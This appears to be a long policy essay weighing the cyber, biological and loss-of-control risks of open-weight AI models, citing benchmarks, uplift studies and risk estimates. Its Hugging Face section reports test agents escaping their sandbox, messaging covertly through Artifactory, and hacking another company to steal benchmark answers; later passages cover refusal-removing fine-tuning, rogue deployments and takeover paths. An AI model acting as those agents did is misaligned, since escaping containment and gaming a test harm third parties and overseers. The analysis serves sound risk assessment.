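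In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worried more about GLM-5.2, which people could already run in private, than about the stronger Mythos. He argued that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a model that helps a little with many tasks could change how they work. One person could direct a team of AI agents (models that use software tools by themselves) to break into a network, stay there and spread.

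Lambert had expected cost to limit the danger. In April he guessed in Interconnects that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. He wrote that the best attackers would get better tools, but nobody would be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

The cost barrier turned out to be much lower than that. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, which is a twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. At one byte per weight, the model fits on a single server with eight H100s, which would cost under $400 a day to rent at the price Hyperstack charged.

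### What open models could do in tests

Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the test, but the leading open-weight models before it clearly didn't. In July, just before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American testing institutes ran that model through ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to progress from reaching the faulty code to crashing the program, then to reading and changing memory it shouldn't touch, and finally to running arbitrary code on the target, the step that lets an attacker take over.

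| Test | Open model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws where the model ran its own code | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best models: 20 of 41 on average |
| 32-step network attack: average step reached | Kimi K3: 17 | Best models: 28.5 |
| 32-step network attack: runs completed | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Best two models: 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Anthropic's test: working browser exploits | GLM-5.3: 50 in 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |

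K3 reached the intermediate stages often enough to beat GLM-5.2, but it never reached the final stage on any of the 41 flaws. That is fairly good evidence of a weakness, but not of a complete inability, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each flaw would still fail on all 41 about one time in eight.

The network result is less comforting. K3 finished the whole attack only once, but an attacker who could run it ten times at the same odds would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. However, the simulated network had no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, an attacker who set off alarms on the first attempt might not get another.

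GLM-5.3 did much better a month later. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that it built working browser exploits in about 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. On this measure, an open model caught up with Mythos Preview a little under five months after Anthropic announced it. CAISI had already found on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

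Building a browser exploit is only part of breaking into an organisation. The security company Irregular tested more of that process with 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover when something failed. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. In those three, it started from one compromised application, reached internal services, found other routes through the network when needed, and wrote and repaired its own scripts to get the data out.

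AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3's score of three out of 13 was the best Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests that use planted flaws. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on a memorized copy of the code. A model can use such a copy to spot an altered line without understanding why the change is dangerous. This doesn't help with natural flaws, because the memorized copy contains them too. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects scores for both open and closed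 models.

### The patch gap

Attackers don't always need to find a flaw themselves, because a published fix can reveal it. Open-source programmers usually publish corrected code before the update reaches users. The time between that publication and users installing the update is called the patch gap. This gap used to be fairly safe because turning a fix into an attack took a skilled person a lot of time.

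Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* showed that a strong closed model, Mythos Preview, could use software fixes to build exploits for N-days, which are flaws that are already public. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, it built eight working exploits on its own. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code.

Epoch AI then tried the same thing with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They gave it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 managed this for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest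 attempt took 12 hours.

The model couldn't build a working attack just by reading the fix. In one attempt, it used a memory flaw to get control inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. It kept diagnosing crashes and adding stages until the attack worked. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. That should make later attacks of this kind harder.

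The price of about $1,000 per version leaves out most of the spending. Epoch spent over $100,000 on Firefox, or about $17,000 for each version it broke, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. A lone amateur probably wouldn't pay that. A criminal group might, since it would pay for the set-up once and could then attack each later version cheaply. Epoch also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome and failed, so the result doesn't carry over to every browser.

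An attacker needs more than a working exploit to commit a successful crime. Lambert points out that the attacker still has to get people to visit the page, and Anthropic lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as separate tasks.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public just after one release, users wait nearly seven days to get it. An attacker who needs two days to build the exploit then has about five days to use it, and longer against anyone who installs updates late. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and avoid releasing several fixes together if attackers could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private conflicts with the open-source habit of developing code in public.

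There are signs of the same pressure outside the laboratory. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September attackers began using a critical flaw in GitLab, a system where programmers store and share code, one day after the flaw was disclosed. This fits Chmura's forecast, but one case can't establish a trend, and attackers sometimes moved that fast before they had AI.

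### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the best-documented AI attack of the year, the attacking models were closed and the defenders used an open one. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had turned off the filters that normally stop risky work and made the models less likely to refuse. The test machines had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through Artifactory, a program that stores copies of packages inside the company.

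There had been warnings before the agents escaped. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its agents had used Artifactory in May to exchange messages with one another, which nobody intended, and in early July they broke into it and caused an outage. They then found another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to escape the test environment, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

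The models identified Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, as a possible source of the answers to ExploitGym, and started attacking it on 9 July. Their base was an unsecured page run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They then used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploads, which let them run code on one of its machines. They collected passwords and keys, spread to several internal clusters over a weekend, and took test solutions from Hugging Face's live database.

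The attack ended on 13 July after about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent ran every destructive cloud command with a setting that only simulates the result. Its goal was apparently to get the test answers, not to cause damage.

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. To find out what the attacker had done, its staff wanted to run a log of more than 17,000 events through a language model. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Attack logs are full of real attack commands, and a filter can't easily distinguish a victim who submits them from a criminal.

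So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen keys and other attack data inside the company, which would have been an advantage even if the closed models had agreed to help.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model had been used. It thought the attacker might have used an open-weight model or a closed one with its safeguards defeated. Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attack had come from its own models. OpenAI says its security team noticed the unusual activity internally, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that the company realised its models were involved only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

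Supporters of open models have a good case to cite in the attack on Hugging Face, which got no help from the leading closed models and real help from a Chinese open one. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further and says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web, and he seems to be right, since few organisations have Hugging Face's chips or staff. A vetted-access scheme could also have given Hugging Face a closed model without the filters, and OpenAI added the company to its own scheme afterwards. But a victim has to arrange such access before an attack. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

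The intrusion also doesn't show that closed models are more dangerous for misuse, because OpenAI's models had their filters off and their refusals weakened at the time, and anyone who downloads an open model can put it in the same state. If open models continue to trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, outsiders may soon have models that can do what GPT-5.6 Sol did in July, though a stronger model that OpenAI never released carried out most of that attack.

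### Black October

So many serious flaws and break-ins became public in the third week of October that people started calling the episode "Black October". The most alarming were two flaws in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. Known as PHP2Shell, they could let an attacker run code on a server remotely. More than 70% of the internet was estimated to be at risk, and the affected sites ranged from Wikimedia to much of the British government, according to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026).

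Defenders had found both flaws using closed models. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol as part of an OpenAI programme to repair open-source software, and Google's security company Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon. A human audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024. The PHP developers left it alone because nobody could see how to turn it into an attack, but the models were able to find a way.

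The trouble came from how the flaws were disclosed. The developers had planned to publish the details and the fix together on 22 October, but moved the release forward a day after somebody mentioned the flaws on a public forum. The developers say that Calif also leaked a video of the attack working and that another company, Chainguard, published fixes six hours early. Attackers were using the flaws before the official fix came out. Silcock concludes that once a project announces a security fix, its users should assume an exploit already exists.

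A new GitLab flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, affected versions that customers had been running on their own servers for 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026). Someone tried to use it against the developers of Alpine Linux, an operating system. The developers had already updated GitLab, but the update did not repair the underlying flaw in Ruby, the language GitLab uses, as The Hacker News reported in *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). They rebuilt the server.

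Some of the October news was about actual attacks. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a newsletter, lists several:

- Microsoft blamed a group aligned with China, Storm-0940, for breaking into the software company ConnectWise. The group used ARTEX, an open tool for automated hacking, against more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts, with about 2,900 login attempts a minute. In some cases it gained privileged access in under three hours.
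- CrowdStrike, a security company, counted four operators who were running campaigns with AI agents. One of them had reached at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina.
- Somebody published a version of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to AI models, with a password stealer inside. The hosting company Zeabur was closing after a break-in that exposed 321,810 accounts.

Much of the rest had happened earlier and was only now being reported. Joshua Achiam reportedly counted about 16 major incidents in the week's news and found that only four had happened that week. Other commentators said that people were mistaking a defensive audit for a victory by attackers, since there was no evidence of large-scale exploitation. The number of newly catalogued software flaws rose from about 4,000 a month in April to 15,000, but this counts flaws discovered, not flaws exploited, and defenders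 found many of them. GLM-5.3 also can't be the main cause of the rise, which began months before Z.ai published the weights.

No major attack has so far been publicly tied to an open-weight model, though in 2024 NTIA cited a much smaller case involving Llama 2. On 6 October Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he knew of no serious attack attributed to GLM-5.3. The October reports don't clearly change this. Le Fil IA names the group behind the ConnectWise attack and its tool, ARTEX, but not the model the tool was using. ARTEX is itself open, but it is a tool that directs a model through an attack, so its openness doesn't reveal which model it used. A fuller account of these campaigns may yet name one.

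### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Lambert argued in early October that the alarm in April had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little sign of much change. If Mythos itself had leaked in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that a leak would have caused more break-ins, but that it would have sped up existing trouble rather than created a new level of risk. He also said that people who feared open weights had made a testable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

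Black October and a steady stream of criticism followed. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the claim, "but I'm nervous about it". He admitted that he should have explained "fine", by which he meant that people would muddle through a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He now thought that the word understated this change for anyone who hadn't expected a period of turbulence, and that some AI safety researchers deserved more credit for having described that turbulence sensibly.

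Some of Lambert's critics had replied that the AI safety community never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered by quoting Wiblin, who had used nearly those words, and argued that what matters is how people hear a warning, especially people in government. That is a reasonable complaint about Wiblin's sentence, but a weaker one against Anthropic, which had said only that the fallout could be severe. Once "fine" includes an expensive period of instability, Lambert and Anthropic disagree more about how to describe the outcome than about what would happen.

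His argument is weaker where it uses September to judge what would have happened in April. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had been working for months with models that attackers didn't have. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If the weights had leaked on 7 April, attackers would have had the same model while those flaws were still in place. The quiet September is therefore partly evidence that the delay worked, and we can't infer from it what would have happened without a delay.

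The value of the delay is hard to judge, though. Finding a flaw doesn't repair it. The PHP developers have also said that Mythos had already examined their code before OpenAI's models found the October flaws in August, so an attacker with Mythos in April might have missed them too.

Lambert also mentions that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had just paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. He doesn't treat this as a test of his claim, because thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help. That seems fair, but it shows how hard the claim is to test. A large theft would be striking evidence in an industry where thefts are rare, but few such industries remain.

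### What a lack of attribution can show

The Hugging Face case suggests that the lack of attacks attributed to open models is weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened. The company had a record of more than 17,000 actions and plenty of staff who understand AI, but it couldn't tell which model had attacked it until it learned the answer from OpenAI. If a criminal had done the same with GLM-5.2 on rented chips, no developer would have had records of the attack, and the model might never have been identified.

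Developers of closed models can find attacks in their own records and report them, which skews the public record towards closed models. Closed models may appear in more published cases because attackers prefer them, or only because their use is monitored.

A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that each serious attack with an open model has a chance a that someone traces it to that model and says so publicly. After k such attacks, if each is traced or missed independently, the chance that nobody has traced any of them is

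(1 − a)^k.

If each serious attack with an open model has a 5% chance of being publicly traced to that model, the chance of seeing no traced cases is 36% after twenty attacks and less than 1% after a hundred. If the chance of tracing is only 1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no traced cases after a hundred attacks. Nobody knows the true figure. But unless tracing is very rare, the absence of traced cases is evidence against there having been hundreds of serious attacks with open models, though it is hardly any evidence against a few dozen.

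In the two months after GLM-5.3 was released, no cyberattack did damage on the scale of shutting down a country's hospitals or payment systems for weeks. Everyone would know about an attack that large, even if no one could tell which model the attackers had used. That none happened is evidence against the prediction that disaster would follow as soon as such a model was released.

It is much weaker evidence against Saxe's worry, which is that ordinary criminals will get more done. That would look like a gradual rise in thefts and extortion, with no single defining event. Even a clear rise after August wouldn't show that open models were responsible, because closed models improved over the same months and the many disclosures gave every attacker more to work with. To identify the cause, investigators would need evidence of which models attackers ran, for instance from seized computers or from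 the companies that rent out the chips.

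## How much could open models add to the risk of biological attack?

Biological attacks are so rare that a year or two without one is very little evidence about the risk. With cyberattacks, people can count incidents and argue about which models the attackers used. The debate about biological attacks therefore relies on rough estimates of very unlikely events, and on experiments in which volunteers try to do parts of the work an attack would require.

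### Why biology differs from software

A contagious disease is much harder to recover from than a cyberattack. A software fix can reach millions of computers within days, and a company can wipe an infected machine and start again. Someone spreading a disease has to succeed only once, because infected people then pass it on. Defenders have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment, then get it to billions of people.

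In Anthropic's position statement of July 2026, Dario Amodei worries that attackers would have a large advantage. He thinks capable models may let someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. If so, a lag of four to seven months is far too short to vaccinate a country, though it is long enough for a browser maker to fix its software.

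AI may also help defenders, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as the threat. Faster vaccine design would help, though trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time.

Most biological weapons couldn't cause a pandemic. Astral Codex Ten points out that the classic ones, such as anthrax and ricin, "don't scale". They harm the people exposed to them but don't start a chain of infections. The enormous death tolls discussed in this debate come from contagious diseases.

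### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological weapons. He estimated that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed and well guarded.

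"In expectation" means an average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is. Under Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, most years would have no extra deaths, and a very few would have millions.

He gives two inputs. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and he thinks open models of this kind would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Taking exactly 0.1% gives

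0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

To reach 100,000 with the same death toll, the added chance would have to be

100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.0033, or about 0.33% a year.

That is one extra pandemic every 300 years, and more than three times 0.1%. Worse pandemics could also account for the difference. For example, a one-in-5,000 annual chance of a pandemic that killed 350 million people would add 70,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt says that much of the risk comes from extreme events, but he doesn't show how he got from his inputs to his total. The figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude, and the table shows how easily it changes.

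| Added chance per year | 3 million deaths | 30 million deaths | 300 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.33% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Greenblatt says the estimate depends a lot on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. The 0.33% follows if they make one attempt every three years and an open model raises the chance that an attempt causes a pandemic by one percentage point. If they make one attempt every thirty years, the expected toll falls to 10,000. Publicity could increase the number of attempts, because a first AI-assisted attack might inspire imitators, as happens with mass shootings in the United States.

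The estimate also assumes that safeguards on closed models would prevent most of this help. If attackers can get the same help from a closed model, publishing the weights adds less risk. The toll should rise as models improve, especially once they can help design new weapons as well as copy known ones.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that publishing the weights instead of selling access brings ordinary economic benefits that large. He still leans towards thinking the benefits of release outweigh the harm, but only because he believes open models reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

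Experience won't settle the matter soon, because even if the added chance really is 0.33% a year, there is a 97% chance of no extra pandemic in ten years.

### What models know

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, wrote the best-known tests of whether models have the relevant expertise. Its Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, but leaves out openly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an early result in which a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. In April 2026 SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test.

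Open models score about as well. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI compared the open-weight model it published in November with twelve others. On the text-only part of the virology test, experts scored 21.1%, Kimi K3 scored 50.5% and GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%. Another SecureBio test covers laboratory work with pathogens that experts consider especially worrying. On that test, a score of 31% is better than the median expert's, and all 13 open models scored between 48.3% and 61%.

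These scores make it hard to argue that open models lack the knowledge. But the tests somewhat overstate how well the models compare with experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues. The tests also measure only whether a model picks the right statements from a list. A person in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly and carry out the advice by hand.

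### What people can do with that knowledge

Uplift studies measure how much better people do with a model than without one. Zhang and colleagues asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology to solve difficult problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. The people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

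The models often did better alone than when novices were asking the questions, so the participants were not using them to their full ability. Nearly 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which casts doubt on Greenblatt's comparison with well-guarded closed models. The study included no laboratory work, and participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

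The results were much less dramatic in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into a group with AI models and a group with only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that stand in for parts of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks.

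AI did seem to help with some of the work. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to learn manual work by watching someone do it.

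The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The novices' task was also easier in some ways than a real attacker's and harder in others. They were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, both of which a terrorist would struggle to obtain. But they could work only during the sessions, while a determined attacker might spend years on it. The AI models dated from mid-2025, so the best open models are now well ahead of them.

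If terrorists without AI have a chance b of causing a pandemic in a given year, and AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as in the trial, then AI adds 0.4 × b to that chance. For this to equal the 0.33% in Greenblatt's sum, b would have to be about 0.8%, or one terrorist pandemic every 120 years even without AI. That seems high for something no terrorist has ever done. So the help measured in 2025 probably isn't enough to produce 100,000 expected deaths a year, unless AI also leads many more people to try. A stronger model or a trained biologist using a model could be enough, but the trial tested neither.

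The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) likewise calls the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and physical laboratory work "a significant constraint". That constraint is weaker for people who already have laboratory skills. After about 22 hours of conversation with GPT-5.5, SecureBio's staff thought that its refusals probably made it less useful to novices but that it might still help experienced people plan.

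### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss before publishing the weights. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who lacked the means to train such a model from scratch.

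They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. Then they trained it to solve biology problems and do research with a web browser. They compared the result with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that didn't refuse requests.

The retrained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests it was about level with o3, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold, the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded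 that gpt-oss did too.

Even so, the study may have underestimated the worst case. The researchers had fairly little specialist training data, used simple tools, and didn't put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, so those models may have been more dangerous than they looked. If so, gpt-oss added even less risk than the study suggests. The study tested only models, so it didn't measure how much a person would have achieved with one.

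Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small steps between releases can add up, as with GPT-2, and think that even small open models might eventually cross the High threshold.

### Where open models stood in late 2026

Closed models had begun to reach that level by the time OpenAI published gpt-oss. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, would give significant help to people with basic technical training. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on which biology questions models should refuse, says that Anthropic's precautions for the later Opus 4.8 reflect evidence that it could plausibly help such people pursue known weapons. Anthropic didn't think the model crossed the higher threshold, which concerns helping experts develop new weapons.

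Open models trail closed ones by months, so some have probably passed Opus 4's level by now, and Greenblatt's condition may already hold. But Anthropic's inability to rule out significant help from Opus 4 doesn't show that the model gives any. Novices in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4 with its safety filters off, among other models, and the measured benefit was modest.

Reflection tried to measure directly how much current open models help novices. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans and gave zero to nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

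That conclusion is too strong for such a small trial. Nobody in it worked without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped. The participants had only five hours and never entered a laboratory. The median is also a poor guide to a danger that comes from the rare person who succeeds. One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. That score may have been due to luck or prior knowledge, but it is the result most worth following up.

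Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as adding no material threat compared with similar open models. A dangerous model could therefore get this rating if similar open models were just as dangerous. Reflection also reports that Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other twelve models refused less than 36%. However, anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

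### Are there enough competent attackers?

Few people want to kill at random on a huge scale, and those who have tried have mostly been bad at it. Astral Codex Ten notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. The list also leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay adds that terrorists already have plenty of cheap ways to do enormous damage and hardly ever use them.

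Greenblatt agrees that the shortage of attackers reduces the risk substantially. But he doubts that anyone can confidently rule out a few slightly competent attempts, and his estimated probabilities are small enough that a few would justify them.

A median of zero is also compatible with a very high average. If 999 attacks out of 1,000 kill nobody and one kills 30 million people, the average is 30,000 deaths per attack. A short record of failures can't rule out such an event either. If terrorists had made 50 serious attempts to start a pandemic and all had failed, that record would not be very surprising even if the chance of success were as high as 6% per attempt. Anyone who wants to dismiss the risk has to show that the extreme case is close to impossible, which the usual failures don't do.

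Astral Codex Ten predicts that a small attack would frighten governments into acting. This depends on AI making bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly. The essay admits that attacks may be too rare to provide that warning. If terrorists try once every two years on average, and models go from helping slightly to helping drastically within one year, there is about a 61% chance that nobody tries during that year and governments get no such warning. The essay responds that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking would alarm governments anyway.

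Even if the warning came, governments would need a measure that works against someone who already has the model.

### How DNA screening changes the sum

An attacker still needs biological material, whatever a model tells them. Many laboratories order custom synthetic DNA from companies that make it. These companies can check whether an order contains dangerous sequences and whether the customer has a legitimate use for them. The check is the same whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or none.

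For years, screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States. On 5 November 2026 the government announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which summarises a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he wasn't sure the agency responsible would get enough money to do the work.

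The policy applies only in the United States and, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out, only to federally funded science, so it is unlikely to cover a terrorist's order. The biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes that suppliers will nevertheless start screening all their customers, and NTI wants Congress to require it. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

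If screening stops a share s of the attacks that would otherwise have caused a pandemic, the expected toll becomes

100,000 × (1 − s).

The biosecurity group Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 give a rough idea of s. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screen and 90% of those catch dangerous orders, one placed with a random supplier has a 72% chance of being stopped. The expected toll would fall from 100,000 to 28,000, or from 30,000 to 8,400 if the added risk is only 0.1%. But an attacker wouldn't choose a supplier at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it unclear which suppliers might let an order through.

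Greenblatt thinks that much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs copy known weapons, but that it wouldn't be enough once AI can substantially help with research into new ones. AI tools may also make dangerous orders harder to recognise. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one possible response, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can tell where a design came from. The mark would help only when the designer's software adds it, and people who run open tools could presumably turn it off.

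Screening also does nothing once a disease is spreading. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness as well. Both would reduce deaths in any pandemic, deliberate or not.

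## Do open models make loss of control more or less likely?

Greenblatt would accept a large expected death toll from biological attacks because he thinks open models make an AI takeover less likely, and a takeover could kill nearly everyone. Whether he is right depends partly on where a takeover would start. Older open models would play little part in a takeover that started with a system only one company had, but if any sufficiently capable copy could start one, every download would add to the danger.

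### Where a takeover would start

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the main danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems until one is too capable for anyone to contain. The writer, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks today's open models can't start this process because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work unaided for long enough. Smaller laboratories couldn't use them to start it either, because AI research takes enormous computing power. On this view, governments need to stop frontier development, which they can do without banning open weights.

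Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, makes a similar argument, although he thinks AI could cause human extinction. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, while its staff are testing a new model. By the time an open model comes out, its developer has tested it and people have been using similarly capable closed models for a while.

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research also comes from inside a frontier company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it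 was very uncertain about both figures. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times if the calculation includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

A system that could double the pace of AI development would still be far from uncontainable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

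Earlier in the year, METR had looked at the danger of agents escaping control, with access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. METR expected the danger to get substantially worse within months.

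All this supports the claim that the danger appears first in the laboratories, but it may not stay there, because open models reach a similar level some months later. Astral Codex Ten answers that closed models, if their makers had managed to align them, would have about six months to warn people and prepare before a dangerous open model arrived. That is a good answer if the leading systems are trustworthy. If they aren't, the danger is already present before open models catch up, and open models matter mainly for whether they help or hinder people trying to deal with it.

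### Escapes during testing

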